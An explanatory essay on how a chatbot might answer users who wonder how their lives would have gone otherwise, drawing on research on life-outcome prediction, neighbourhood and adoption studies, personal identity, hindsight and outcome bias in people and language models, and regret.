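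- *Irreducible error* is the variation among people who look identical in the data. If ten children have the same answers to every question but different grades, no method can predict all ten correctly from those answers.
- *Learning error* is the gap between the model's prediction for such a group and the group's true average. It arises because the model has seen too few similar children or uses the wrong kind of formula.

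The researchers found several sources of irreducible error through the interviews. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a stable early childhood, and the model predicted a GPA of 3.06. After the age-nine survey, her father died and her mother became depressed, and Salganik and Edin report that Bella's GPA at 15 was 1.50. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15 for Charles, but his actual GPA was 1.75 because he spent that term doing online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

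Other causes were already present when the children were nine, but the survey did not record them. Lola did much better than predicted, and an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey answered in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

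More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding questions can reduce irreducible error, but the model then has more to learn from the same few thousand families. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even 1,000 variables, in a model that lets every pair interact, would require 500,500 separate estimates.

The technician's gap is about 30 years, compared with six years between the surveys at ages 9 and 15. An imagined childhood in the suburbs would have had its own deaths, neighbours and bad terms in the basement, and the technician can't report any of them. Their knowledge of their actual life helps only if it reveals something they would have had in either childhood, such as a talent for mathematics or a heart defect.

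The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study (*Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*). Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure usually did little better than a simple one. These results come from half of the families, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check.

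In a later competition in the Netherlands, researchers had access to a detailed survey and government records on the whole population, and tried to predict who would have a child within three years. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model using the government records identified 64% of the people who had a child, and that 55% of those it predicted would have a child did. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.59 out of a possible 1.

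The best survey model scored 0.76, but a model that used only people's stated plans for having children scored 0.64, and most of the competition's survey models scored no higher than that. Much of the useful information was in what people intended, and a chatbot can't ask the version of the user who grew up in the suburbs what they intend.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a model could do if chance in conception and pregnancy were the only obstacle. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and this kind of chance affected births, and found a ceiling between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Chance therefore rules out perfect prediction, but the models scored well below the ceiling.

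### Models that write out whole lives

The Fragile Families entrants predicted one outcome at a time. Several newer models instead treat a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. An early one, life2vec, was trained on records of six million Danes and could predict outcomes such as early death. But in the Dutch competition, a version of life2vec and a large language model trained on life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 scored by an established method that combines many decision trees.

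In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and trained it further on the lives of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. Each life was written as a list of events, such as finishing school, starting a job, marrying, having a child and falling ill. Given someone's life up to a random point, LifeSentence correctly predicts both the type of the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the next-best method.

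Most of that advantage comes from predicting when events happen. LifeSentence gets the type of event right 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the next-best method. Some events are easy to predict from the one before. For example, people who start military service nearly always finish it. The 35.3% can't be compared directly with the scores in the Fragile Families Challenge, where researchers predicted particular outcomes six years ahead, whatever else happened in between.

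LifeSentence can also write out the rest of a life, 23 years on average, which looks much more like an answer to the technician's question. But it produces a single life rather than a range of possible ones with probabilities, and Liu and colleagues warn that it lacks a calibrated measure of uncertainty, which they consider critical before anyone applies the model to individuals. (Records of real lives could also help train a chatbot to state its uncertainty.) LifeSentence's 20 types of event also don't include moving home, so they can't represent a childhood somewhere else.

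### What goes together and what makes a difference

Liu and colleagues present LifeSentence as a tool for "counterfactual exploration". Cabezas and Montorsi (2025) go further in *Life Sequence Transformer*, saying that their model, trained on about 1.65 million Italian work histories, can generate counterfactual lives without a separate control group. A researcher cuts off a person's history at some point, either changes what happens next or lets the model generate it, and reads the continuation.

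The difficulty is confounding, as it was with the selective colleges. A model can learn which events go together without learning what would happen if someone changed one of them. Suppose 100 families live in the same housing project. In 50 of them a parent has steady work, and their children will earn $50,000 a year whether or not the family moves. The children of the other 50 will earn $30,000 either way, so moving has no effect on anyone's earnings. But 40 of the families with steady work move to the suburbs, and only 10 of the others do.

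- The children who moved earn (40 × $50,000 + 10 × $30,000) ÷ 50, or $46,000 on average.
- The children who stayed earn (10 × $50,000 + 40 × $30,000) ÷ 50, or $34,000 on average.

If the records leave out the parents' work, a model trained on them will learn that children who moved earn $12,000 more as adults. Adding a move to the technician's childhood will then raise the generated adult's earnings by $12,000, even though moving has no effect on earnings. The model would correctly predict which children tend to earn more but be wrong about how a move would have changed the technician's life. Including the parents' work in the records would remove this particular error, so the problem is whatever caused families to move but wasn't recorded.

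Liu and colleagues test LifeSentence by asking it to predict, complete and reorder real lives. Good results on these tasks don't show that it can predict what would have followed from a different event. LifeSentence reproduces the drop in mothers' earnings after a birth, but Liu and colleagues can't tell how much such patterns come from the survey and how much from stereotypes in the text the language model first learned from.

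Cabezas and Montorsi test causal effects more directly. To estimate what motherhood costs women in earnings, they cut off each woman's history a year before her first maternity leave and had the model generate a career without children. The estimated loss over the first ten years was 13.4%, close to the 11.0% they got by comparing mothers with similar women who had no children. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on the same kind of records, so both estimates could be wrong if women who were about to have children differed in some way the records don't show.

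An old Italian unemployment rule provides a harder test. Workers who lost their jobs after turning 40 could receive a benefit for longer than those who lost them just before. People on either side of that birthday are otherwise much alike, so a jump in the length of the benefit must come from the rule. Among workers within a year of the cutoff, the real jump was about 4.2 months, while the model produced 0.2. It had learned that older workers receive the benefit for longer, but as a gradual increase with age rather than a jump at 40. Cabezas and Montorsi suggest that the model had too few cases to learn from, since fewer than 1% of the histories included the benefit.

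The results also depended on where they cut the histories. Italians born in January actually retired about 7.5 months later than those born in December. The model gave a gap of 9.1 months when the history stopped one year before retirement and 11.0 months when it stopped four years before. For the technician, the cut would have to come in early childhood, before any work history begins. Cabezas and Montorsi accept that such choices raise basic questions about what a counterfactual life is.

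### Children who did move

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden causes by letting a lottery decide who moves. The US government did this in the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York between 1994 and 1998. Some families won a voucher that helped pay their rent only if they moved to a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10%. Others won an ordinary housing voucher, and a control group received no voucher through the experiment.

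*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax records to see how the children were doing as adults. Among those who were under 13 when the lottery was held, winning the restricted voucher raised average income in the mid-twenties by about $1,600 a year. Only about half of these families used the voucher, so the estimated gain for the children who moved was roughly twice as large, at $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average. The children who moved were also more likely to go to college.

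Children who were 13 or older gained nothing, and their later incomes were somewhat lower than the control group's, though the difference could have been due to chance. Chetty, Hendren and Katz suggest that moving disrupts a child's life at any age, but younger children have more years in the better neighbourhood to make up for it. The answer to the technician's question about growing up somewhere else therefore depends on whether the technician imagines leaving at 4 or at 15.

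This is unusually good evidence about growing up in Baltimore public housing in the 1990s. But it gives only an average for families who volunteered and used the voucher, and, as with the two universities, an average leaves wide bounds on what would have happened to one person. It is also compatible with the poor predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge because, as Lundberg and colleagues note, researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary enormously.

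### Children who got other parents

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the adoption agency Holt International came close to assigning parents by lottery. It placed Korean children with American families largely in the order in which the families' applications came through, so among approved families, more educated parents could not choose more promising children. The economist Bruce Sacerdote (2007) used this in *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?* to study how the adoptees turned out.

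Sacerdote compared adoptees in small families where both parents had college degrees with those in large families where neither did. The first group completed about 0.75 years more education and were 16 percentage points more likely to graduate from college. Parents' education and the number of children in the home mattered more than the parents' income or the neighbourhood.

Sacerdote also estimated that the home shared with adoptive siblings accounted for 14% of the variation in adoptees' years of education, 35% in the selectivity of the college they attended and 33% in their drinking. The education figure looks small partly because variance is a squared measure. If a typical person's schooling differs from the average by two years, a home that is better than average by a typical amount would add √0.14 × 2, or about 0.75 years.

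These results apply to homes that an adoption agency had approved. They can't show the effect of escaping a violent home, or of growing up in one, because the agency tried to exclude such homes. Hennessey's case is a reason to be careful. If the technician's parents beat them, a chatbot should not use adoption studies to suggest that other parents would have made little difference.

### Whether it would still be the same person

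An adoptee raised by other parents is still the same child, but it is less clear that the technician could have had different *biological* parents. The philosopher Saul Kripke considered this in his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, using Queen Elizabeth II as the example. The Trumans might have had a daughter who looked just like Elizabeth and even became queen, but Kripke thought she would have been someone else. To imagine a different life for Elizabeth, we start with her and change what happens next, and before her conception there is no Elizabeth to start with. Philosophers call Kripke's view the necessity of origin.

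Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that if your parents had not conceived you within about a month of when they did, you would never have existed. A different month means a different egg and sperm. Each parent can pass on about 8.4 million combinations of chromosomes (2 to the power of 23), so a couple has about 70 trillion possible combinations, even without counting the pieces that chromosomes swap with each other. Parfit's claim is weaker than Kripke's, because a clinic could in principle freeze the same egg and sperm and use them years later. For ordinary conceptions, though, almost any change in the parents' earlier lives would have led to a different child.

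So if the technician's parents had moved to Seattle two years before the technician was born, they would almost certainly have had a different child. On this view, the question "Who would I have been?" has no answer, because the technician would never have existed.

David Lewis offered a way to resist this. On his view, nobody exists in more than one possible world. "I might have grown up in Seattle" is true if some world contains a *counterpart*, someone who resembles the speaker closely enough and grew up in Seattle. What counts as close enough depends on the conversation. If the technician is thinking of themselves as their parents' eldest child, the eldest child in a world where the family lived in Seattle may qualify, even if that child came from a different egg.

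Kripke objected to counterparts because people care about what might have happened to *them*, not to somebody similar. The objection seems strong when the technician wonders what they missed, since a stranger's happy childhood in Seattle is not something they lost. It is weaker when they only want to know what kind of child their parents would have raised there. The word "I" can mean either the technician or a similar person, and most people never have to choose between the two meanings.

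The necessity of origin also doesn't imply that a person raised differently would have become a similar adult. If a family in Seoul had adopted the technician at birth, the technician would still be the same person by Kripke's standard, but would speak another language, love other people and remember nothing of Baltimore.

### Saying this in a reply

A chatbot can deal with nearly all of this by choosing a sensible reading. "With other parents" usually means "raised by other parents", and "somewhere else" usually means that the same child grew up there. The technician doesn't need to hear about Kripke:

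> I'll imagine the same baby in a different home. If your family had moved to a low-poverty neighbourhood while you were small, there's a good chance it would have helped. In a 1990s experiment on such moves, which included Baltimore, children who moved before they were 13 earned about 30% more in their mid-twenties, on average. Those who moved as teenagers didn't gain. Being raised by other parents could have made a difference too, especially to how far you went in school. But I can't tell you who you'd be. Researchers who knew thousands of facts about each child couldn't predict their grades six years later with much accuracy. When you picture a different childhood, is the place different or the people?

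The first sentence deals with identity in ten words, and the user can correct it. "A good chance" slightly overstates the experiment's result, which was an average gain, not the share of children who gained, so a stricter chatbot would say that moving "helped on average". The closing question matters because the evidence on neighbourhoods and on parents comes from different studies, and because someone who answers "the people" may have something harder to talk about.

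Sometimes the sensible reading of the question is the one philosophers worry about, in which the user would never have existed. If a user asks who they would be if their mother had married her first boyfriend, a chatbot shouldn't describe a taller, richer version of them, because a child of that couple would be a different person. It is enough to say, "She might have had children with him, but they wouldn't have been you." The chatbot could then offer to imagine the boyfriend as a stepfather, so that the user still exists in the story. It should be gentler with someone who says that their mother would have been happier if she had never met their father. That user wouldn't have existed either, but a person in that mood could easily hear this as agreement that they should not have been born.

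## A warning sign missed, and the effect of knowing how it ended

Someone who asks "Where would I be now if I had not ignored the obvious signs?" has already decided that the signs were obvious and that they ignored them. If a chatbot goes straight to describing the better life, it agrees that the user was foolish without knowing whether they were. That would be sycophantic, even though the agreement doesn't please the user.

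Imagine a 50-year-old who managed a shop for a furniture chain until the chain went bankrupt in 2019. They lost their job and $80,000 of retirement savings, all of it invested in the company's shares. They now list three warning signs: the finance director resigned, head office stopped hiring, and suppliers began to demand payment in advance.

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot wording in news that biases readers, gives "The warning signs were all there" as an example of wording that makes an outcome look predictable after the fact. A writer can still fairly conclude that the pessimists were right, as long as they admit that the outcome was uncertain at the time.

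### A war with four endings

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as having been more likely or more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence, which gave each group a different ending as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage.

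| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Across six versions of the experiment, each of the 24 endings seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. But only about 2% of the students who read an ending called it certain, as the shop manager does.

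The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A resignation at head office could become a "sign" in the same way.

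Raising an estimate after learning the outcome isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how well they fought, and Fischhoff accepts that learning could explain part of the change. Two further experiments are harder to explain that way. In one, 80 students read an ending but had to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In the other, students guessed how people who hadn't read an ending would answer, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. So the manager may well be wrong about what they, or a more attentive colleague, would have concluded in 2018.

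### Misremembered predictions

People also misremember predictions they actually made. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates and said which events they thought had happened. If they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had, and for the other events they tended to remember giving a lower one. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 84% of those asked three to six months after the trips showed this bias for events they believed had happened.

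In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people similarly misremembered how confident they had been before a task, recalling a level closer to how well they then did. Training meant to improve their judgement of their own performance did not significantly change this bias.

Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004 and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, this puts the typical person who knows the outcome at about the 65th percentile of those who don't. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues reproduced the second experiment with 890 people in 2021, but Seda and colleagues failed in 2025 and concluded that the original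 had low replicability. The exact figures from 1975 therefore deserve less trust than the general effect, which researchers have also found by other methods.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In a 2012 review, the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divided hindsight bias into three levels: memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. After the chain's bankruptcy, a manager might falsely remember having predicted it, think the chain was bound to fail, or think they should have seen it coming.

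One of these can be true without the others. If the finance director had been hiding enormous debts, the bankruptcy may have been inevitable even though no shop manager could have foreseen it. A chatbot should therefore find out which of the three the user means. An old email can correct a false memory, and other ways events could have gone are a reason to doubt that the bankruptcy was inevitable. Whether the manager could have foreseen it depends on what they knew or could easily have found out.

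Courts have to judge foreseeability too. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the city of L'Aquila about an earthquake that killed 300 people. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence. The original court's written reasons blamed them for careless reassurance rather than for failing to predict the earthquake. This conflicts with Bernstein's (2016) suggestion in *Looking Backward and Forward* that the court thought they "should have known" more than anyone could have known. People can be at fault for not checking something even when they could not have known what would happen, and this may be true of the manager.

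### Considering other endings

Telling people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce hindsight bias in Fischhoff's experiments. Having them think about how things could have turned out differently works better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the diagnosis. Those who had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. In the manager's case, a buyer could have rescued the chain, or it could have closed half its shops and survived.

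Asking people for more alternatives can increase hindsight bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) used the British–Gurkha war again and asked people to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more bias. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as evidence that the actual ending was the likely one. In a second experiment, people who furrowed their brows while listing alternatives, which makes thinking feel harder, also showed more bias.

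A chatbot can write ten alternatives in a few seconds. If the harm comes from the effort of thinking of them, it should disappear when the user only has to read them. This is an inference, because Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied people who produced their own lists. The benefit could disappear too, since a user who skims a list hasn't done the thinking. A long list might also mislead the opposite way, by making a failing company look as if it could easily have recovered. It seems safer for the chatbot to ask the manager for one alternative, add one or two plausible ones, and say roughly how likely they were.

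### Models that know the ending

A chatbot usually learns the ending along with the rest of the story, so hindsight could bias its judgement too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some models. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues found much larger hindsight effects in models' judgements of legal responsibility than in people's.

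Recent models behave differently from people in at least one test. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one conversation, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In another, Jhang told it that the outcome had happened, but asked it to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates when they knew the outcome, the opposite of the human error. Gemini's estimates dropped by an average of about 2 points at its low setting and 4 at its high setting. Without the instruction to ignore the outcome, Claude's estimates were about 4 points higher.

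Jhang could not identify the cause, and the models may have seen these publicly available situations during training. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one did not reliably help either. It brought Gemini's high setting closer to its original predictions, but made gpt-oss-120b about 10 points worse at recognising that an outcome it had just read about had happened. This doesn't test Arkes's remedy, because the five estimates were of one outcome, not of five different endings.

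The manager's story is harder than these short situations because someone who knows the ending has chosen what goes into it, mentioning the resignation and leaving out, say, a good Christmas season. A medical comparison suggests how much this can matter. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares how well models diagnose patients from hospital records available at arrival and from histories doctors wrote at discharge. Models were right 19.8 percentage points more often with the discharge histories. Deleting the names of diagnoses and related terms left the gap almost unchanged, at 20.3 points. These figures are an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, since the discharge histories may also be more complete. Even so, a chatbot probably can't make the manager's account neutral just by leaving out the bankruptcy.

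A model's training text may contain the same slant. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that models learn from accounts written after the events as well as from reports from the time. Journalists have much more reason to revisit a finance director's resignation if the company later collapses than if nothing happens. A model trained on many such stories may overestimate how often resignations lead to bankruptcy.

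One possible remedy is to consult a copy of the model that hasn't been given the ending. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this on 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. When they told GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know someone's race and gender, its answers moved further from those it gave when they withheld those details. The average gap rose from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale. Showing the model the answer of a copy that had never seen those details brought the gap below its original level.

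A chatbot could try Christian and Mazor's approach with the manager, although they did not test it on knowledge of outcomes. It could describe the chain as it was in spring 2018 to a fresh copy of itself and ask what would probably happen next. The copy would still depend on the facts the manager chose to mention, so the chatbot should first ask the manager what was going well at the time.

### Good decisions that end badly

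The quality of a decision depends on what the person knew or could reasonably have found out, while the result also depends on luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias because people can know the exact odds of a gamble and still think less of it after it loses.

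The manager's signs could be real and still not make bankruptcy obvious, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 similar chains go bankrupt within two years. The finance director resigns and hiring stops at 40 of those 50 chains, but the same happens at 190 of the 950 that survive. The signs appeared at 80% of the chains that went bankrupt, so in hindsight they seem hard to miss. But in 2018 the manager could only have known that their chain was one of the 230 with the signs. Of those, 40 would go bankrupt, a chance of about 17%.

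With a 17% chance of bankruptcy, the manager's decision to stay in the job was probably reasonable, since a new job has risks of its own. Keeping all their retirement savings in the company's shares was a poor decision even if the chance was only 5%, because a bankruptcy would take the job and the savings together, and the manager could have spread the money across other investments at little cost. Knowing that the company went bankrupt makes both decisions look equally foolish.

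Language models can also learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. Nakayashiki's study created 256 imaginary tasks, each with two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, with access to the full record of both tools. Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time after reading the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Much of the effect came from tasks where the record didn't show whether failures were independent, so switching tools was sometimes a defensible response to a possible fault.

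The instruction for writing the lesson was to work out why the run had failed, which suggests that someone made a mistake. The manager's question has the same effect. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew before the outcome, the rate fell to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the model to conclude that nothing needed to change lowered it to 3.1%. Neither worked for every model. With the three sentences, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped choosing the worse tool, but Mistral Large 4 didn't improve.

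### An exchange with the manager

Anthropic's constitution discusses a similar case, in which someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have done something differently. Askell and colleagues write that Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It could point out that hindsight creates clarity that wasn't available at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. This is good advice if the signs really were unclear. If a vet had told the owner to bring the animal in that week, blaming hindsight would be a comforting falsehood. A chatbot therefore needs to know what happened before it can offer that comfort, and it could begin by asking the manager:

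> Which of these signs did you know about at the time, and what did you think they meant? Once we know how something ended, we often remember the signs as clearer than they were, so an old email or message could help you check. Was there anything that made you think the company would be all right?

Suppose the manager replies that they knew about the resignation and the hiring freeze, but read about the suppliers only after the bankruptcy. The chain had stopped hiring once before, in 2012, and recovered. They have also found a letter from their retirement plan, dated March 2018, which advised them not to keep more than a tenth of their savings in one company. They remember reading it and meaning to do something about it. The chatbot could then answer:

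> From what you've told me, I don't think the bankruptcy was obvious. Finance directors leave healthy companies too, and the last hiring freeze had ended well. Staying in your job seems like a reasonable decision that turned out badly. But the letter's advice about the shares was good whether or not the chain was in trouble, and following it would probably have saved most of what they were worth that spring. An old statement should show how much that was. I can't tell you what job you'd have now.

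The chatbot rejects the word "obvious" because of particular facts, so different facts should change its answer. If the manager had found a 2018 message telling a friend that the chain would be bankrupt within a year, the chatbot should accept that they had seen it coming. It could then ask why they stayed, since a sick child or a lack of other jobs nearby could still have made staying reasonable.

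The chatbot can also give an unusually firm answer to "Where would I be now?", because the share price in March 2018 is on record. But the answer depends on the sale date, and someone who knows when the price collapsed can always choose the best day to sell. The chatbot uses the date of the letter because the manager had a good reason to act then. The money would have gone into something else, which could have risen or fallen, so the chatbot says "probably" and values the shares as of that spring rather than today.

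## A different partner, and the effects of imagining a better or worse life

A chatbot has much less evidence to use when someone asks, "Would I have been happier if I had married the other person?" than in the case of the shop manager, who could look up an old share price. Economists can compare students who had the same college offers, and a lottery once decided which families got help to leave public housing, but no experiment assigns people to spouses.

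In an invented example, a 46-year-old nurse asks an AI who they would have become if they had married Robin, whose proposal they turned down at 26 after three years together. The nurse married Chris four years later, and the two are still together. Last week Robin posted photographs of a fifteenth wedding anniversary on a terrace overlooking the sea. *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking* (Roese, 2009) includes marrying someone else among the possibilities that most people ponder at least once in a while.

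The chatbot could describe the marriage to Robin as happy or miserable, and almost nothing the nurse has said would contradict either description. The choice still matters, because people feel and behave differently after imagining a better life than after imagining a worse one.

### Better lives and worse ones

An upward counterfactual is an imagined alternative better than what happened, and a downward counterfactual is a worse one. "Robin and I would have laughed every day" is upward, while "Robin and I would have divorced by 30" is downward.

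People judge what happened to them partly by comparing it with the alternative they imagine. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2015), a review of the psychology, gives the example of Olympic medallists. Observers thought that silver medallists looked unhappier than bronze medallists when the athletes learned their places, presumably because the silver medallists were thinking about gold and the bronze medallists about no medal. Tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia mostly imagined how it could have been worse, and saw themselves as lucky survivors rather than unlucky victims.

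Unlike the tourists, most people imagine better alternatives more often than worse ones, especially after bad events. So a nurse who brings up Robin has probably already imagined the happy version.

According to Byrne, upward counterfactuals, in which people imagine a better outcome, can help them do better next time but make them feel worse now. Downward counterfactuals, in which people imagine a worse outcome, can console them but don't help them learn from mistakes.

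### Which events people undo

In 1982 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the simulation heuristic, in which people answer many questions about causes and chances by running a simulation in their heads. Galinsky, Moskowitz and Skurnik compare this to conducting an experiment, but unlike in a real experiment, the same person decides both what to change and how it turns out.

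People are also selective about what they change. Kahneman and Tversky found that close calls, such as barely missing a flight, often make people think about the alternative. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* (Howlett and Paulus, 2013) illustrates another of their findings with two drivers stuck in traffic, one on a country road and one in a city at rush hour. The driver on the country road is more likely to imagine a clear road, because traffic there is surprising. *Opposites in Reasoning Processes* (Branchini, Capitani and colleagues, 2021) adds that people tend to change the first event in a causal chain rather than the last, and to replace uncontrollable events with controllable ones.

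When people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, the event they change may not be the one they blame. In a story that Byrne discusses, Mr Jones drives home by an unusual route and a drunk driver swerves into him. People say that the drunk driver caused the crash, but they think, "If only Mr Jones had taken his usual route."

The nurse could be doing the same thing. Suppose the last three years have been hard because of night shifts and Chris's back injury. Refusing Robin is much easier to imagine undoing than either of these, because it was a single decision, the nurse made it, and it nearly went the other way. But the nurse might still have worked night shifts after marrying Robin. A chatbot that accepts the nurse's branch point without comment may spend the whole conversation on a decision that has little to do with why the nurse is unhappy.

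### Regret for what people did and didn't do

In 1994 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec reported that people's recent regrets tend to be about things they did, while their lifelong regrets tend to be about things they failed to do. In one of their studies, 84% of people looking back over their whole lives chose something they hadn't done as their greater regret. The website Silicon Canals points out that this figure came from only 32 people.

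Later studies found a smaller shift or none. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, collected regrets from about 2,600 people. Actions made up 58% of the recent regrets, while the lifetime regrets split 51 to 49. Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022 with 988 Americans, and FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* lists the outcome as mixed. Three of the four studies showed the pattern, though more weakly than in 1994. The fourth, which did not, is the closest to the nurse's situation because it asked people about their own recent and lifetime regrets.

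*What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, a study of 500 adults, found that people reported more lifetime regrets about things they hadn't done, but that regrets about things they had done were slightly more intense. People who felt more justified in a decision regretted it less. The study found no sign that regrets about inaction grow more intense with time. So a chatbot has no good basis for telling the nurse that the chances people don't take are the ones that hurt most.

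The nurse's regret could be about an action, refusing the proposal, or an inaction, not marrying Robin. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What You See is What You Regret* that which kind people feel depends largely on which option has their attention. In one of their experiments, 98 people played a roulette-style game in which they chose one of 36 numbers. In some rounds, a banner listed between one and 16 "hot" numbers. After losing, players rated from 0 to 100 how much they regretted choosing their number and how much they regretted not choosing the winning one. Both ratings were about 4 points higher when there had been a banner, but they fell by about half a point for each extra number it listed.

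These effects are small even in roulette, and losing a tiny bet is very different from a marriage. Still, a detailed portrait of life with Robin would focus all the attention on one option. Mentioning that the nurse could also have stayed single, or met someone else at 35, may make Robin seem less like the only alternative.

Howlett and Paulus report that people are also more likely to expect regret when they know they will find out how the other option turned out. Someone who will hear the lottery result either way is more likely to buy a ticket, apparently for fear of learning that they would have won. The nurse will never find out how marriage to Robin would have turned out, which may have offered some protection from regret. A chatbot's confident description of that marriage could feel like the missing result, even though the chatbot made it up.

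### Imagining never having met

Thinking about a different past can also make people happier with the present. *It's a Wonderful Life* (Koo, Algoe and colleagues, 2008) takes its title from the 1946 film in which an angel shows a despairing man the world as it would have been without him. The researchers reasoned that people get used to good things, and that imagining how a good thing might never have happened makes it surprising again.

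Their fourth study had 88 participants who had been in a relationship for at least five years, and for almost 14 on average. They rated their satisfaction with the relationship, and at least two weeks later they wrote for 15 to 20 minutes on a randomly assigned topic. Some described how they might never have met their partner or got together. Others described how they did meet, and a control group wrote about a typical day or a friend. Everyone then rated their relationship again. Another 16 people read about one of the two partner tasks without doing it and predicted how they would feel afterwards.

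| Writing task | Average change in satisfaction (7-point scale) | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| How they might never have met | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| How they met | −0.03 | +0.38 |
| A typical day or a friend | +0.01 | not asked |

The predictions were the opposite of the results, and 14 of the 16 predictors said they would rather write about how they met. An earlier study in the same paper, with 60 students, found a similar benefit for other good events. Students who wrote about how an event might never have happened rated their mood at 5.67 out of 7, while those who wrote about why it was bound to happen rated theirs at 4.77.

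The effect on couples was small and barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). Koo and colleagues describe the exercise as making happy people a little happier. They excluded anyone whose satisfaction was below the sample's average, so the study can't show what happens to someone in an unhappy marriage. Scientific American's commentary *What If I'd Never Met My Husband* raises the possibility that the exercise could backfire in people who are less happy or tend to ruminate.

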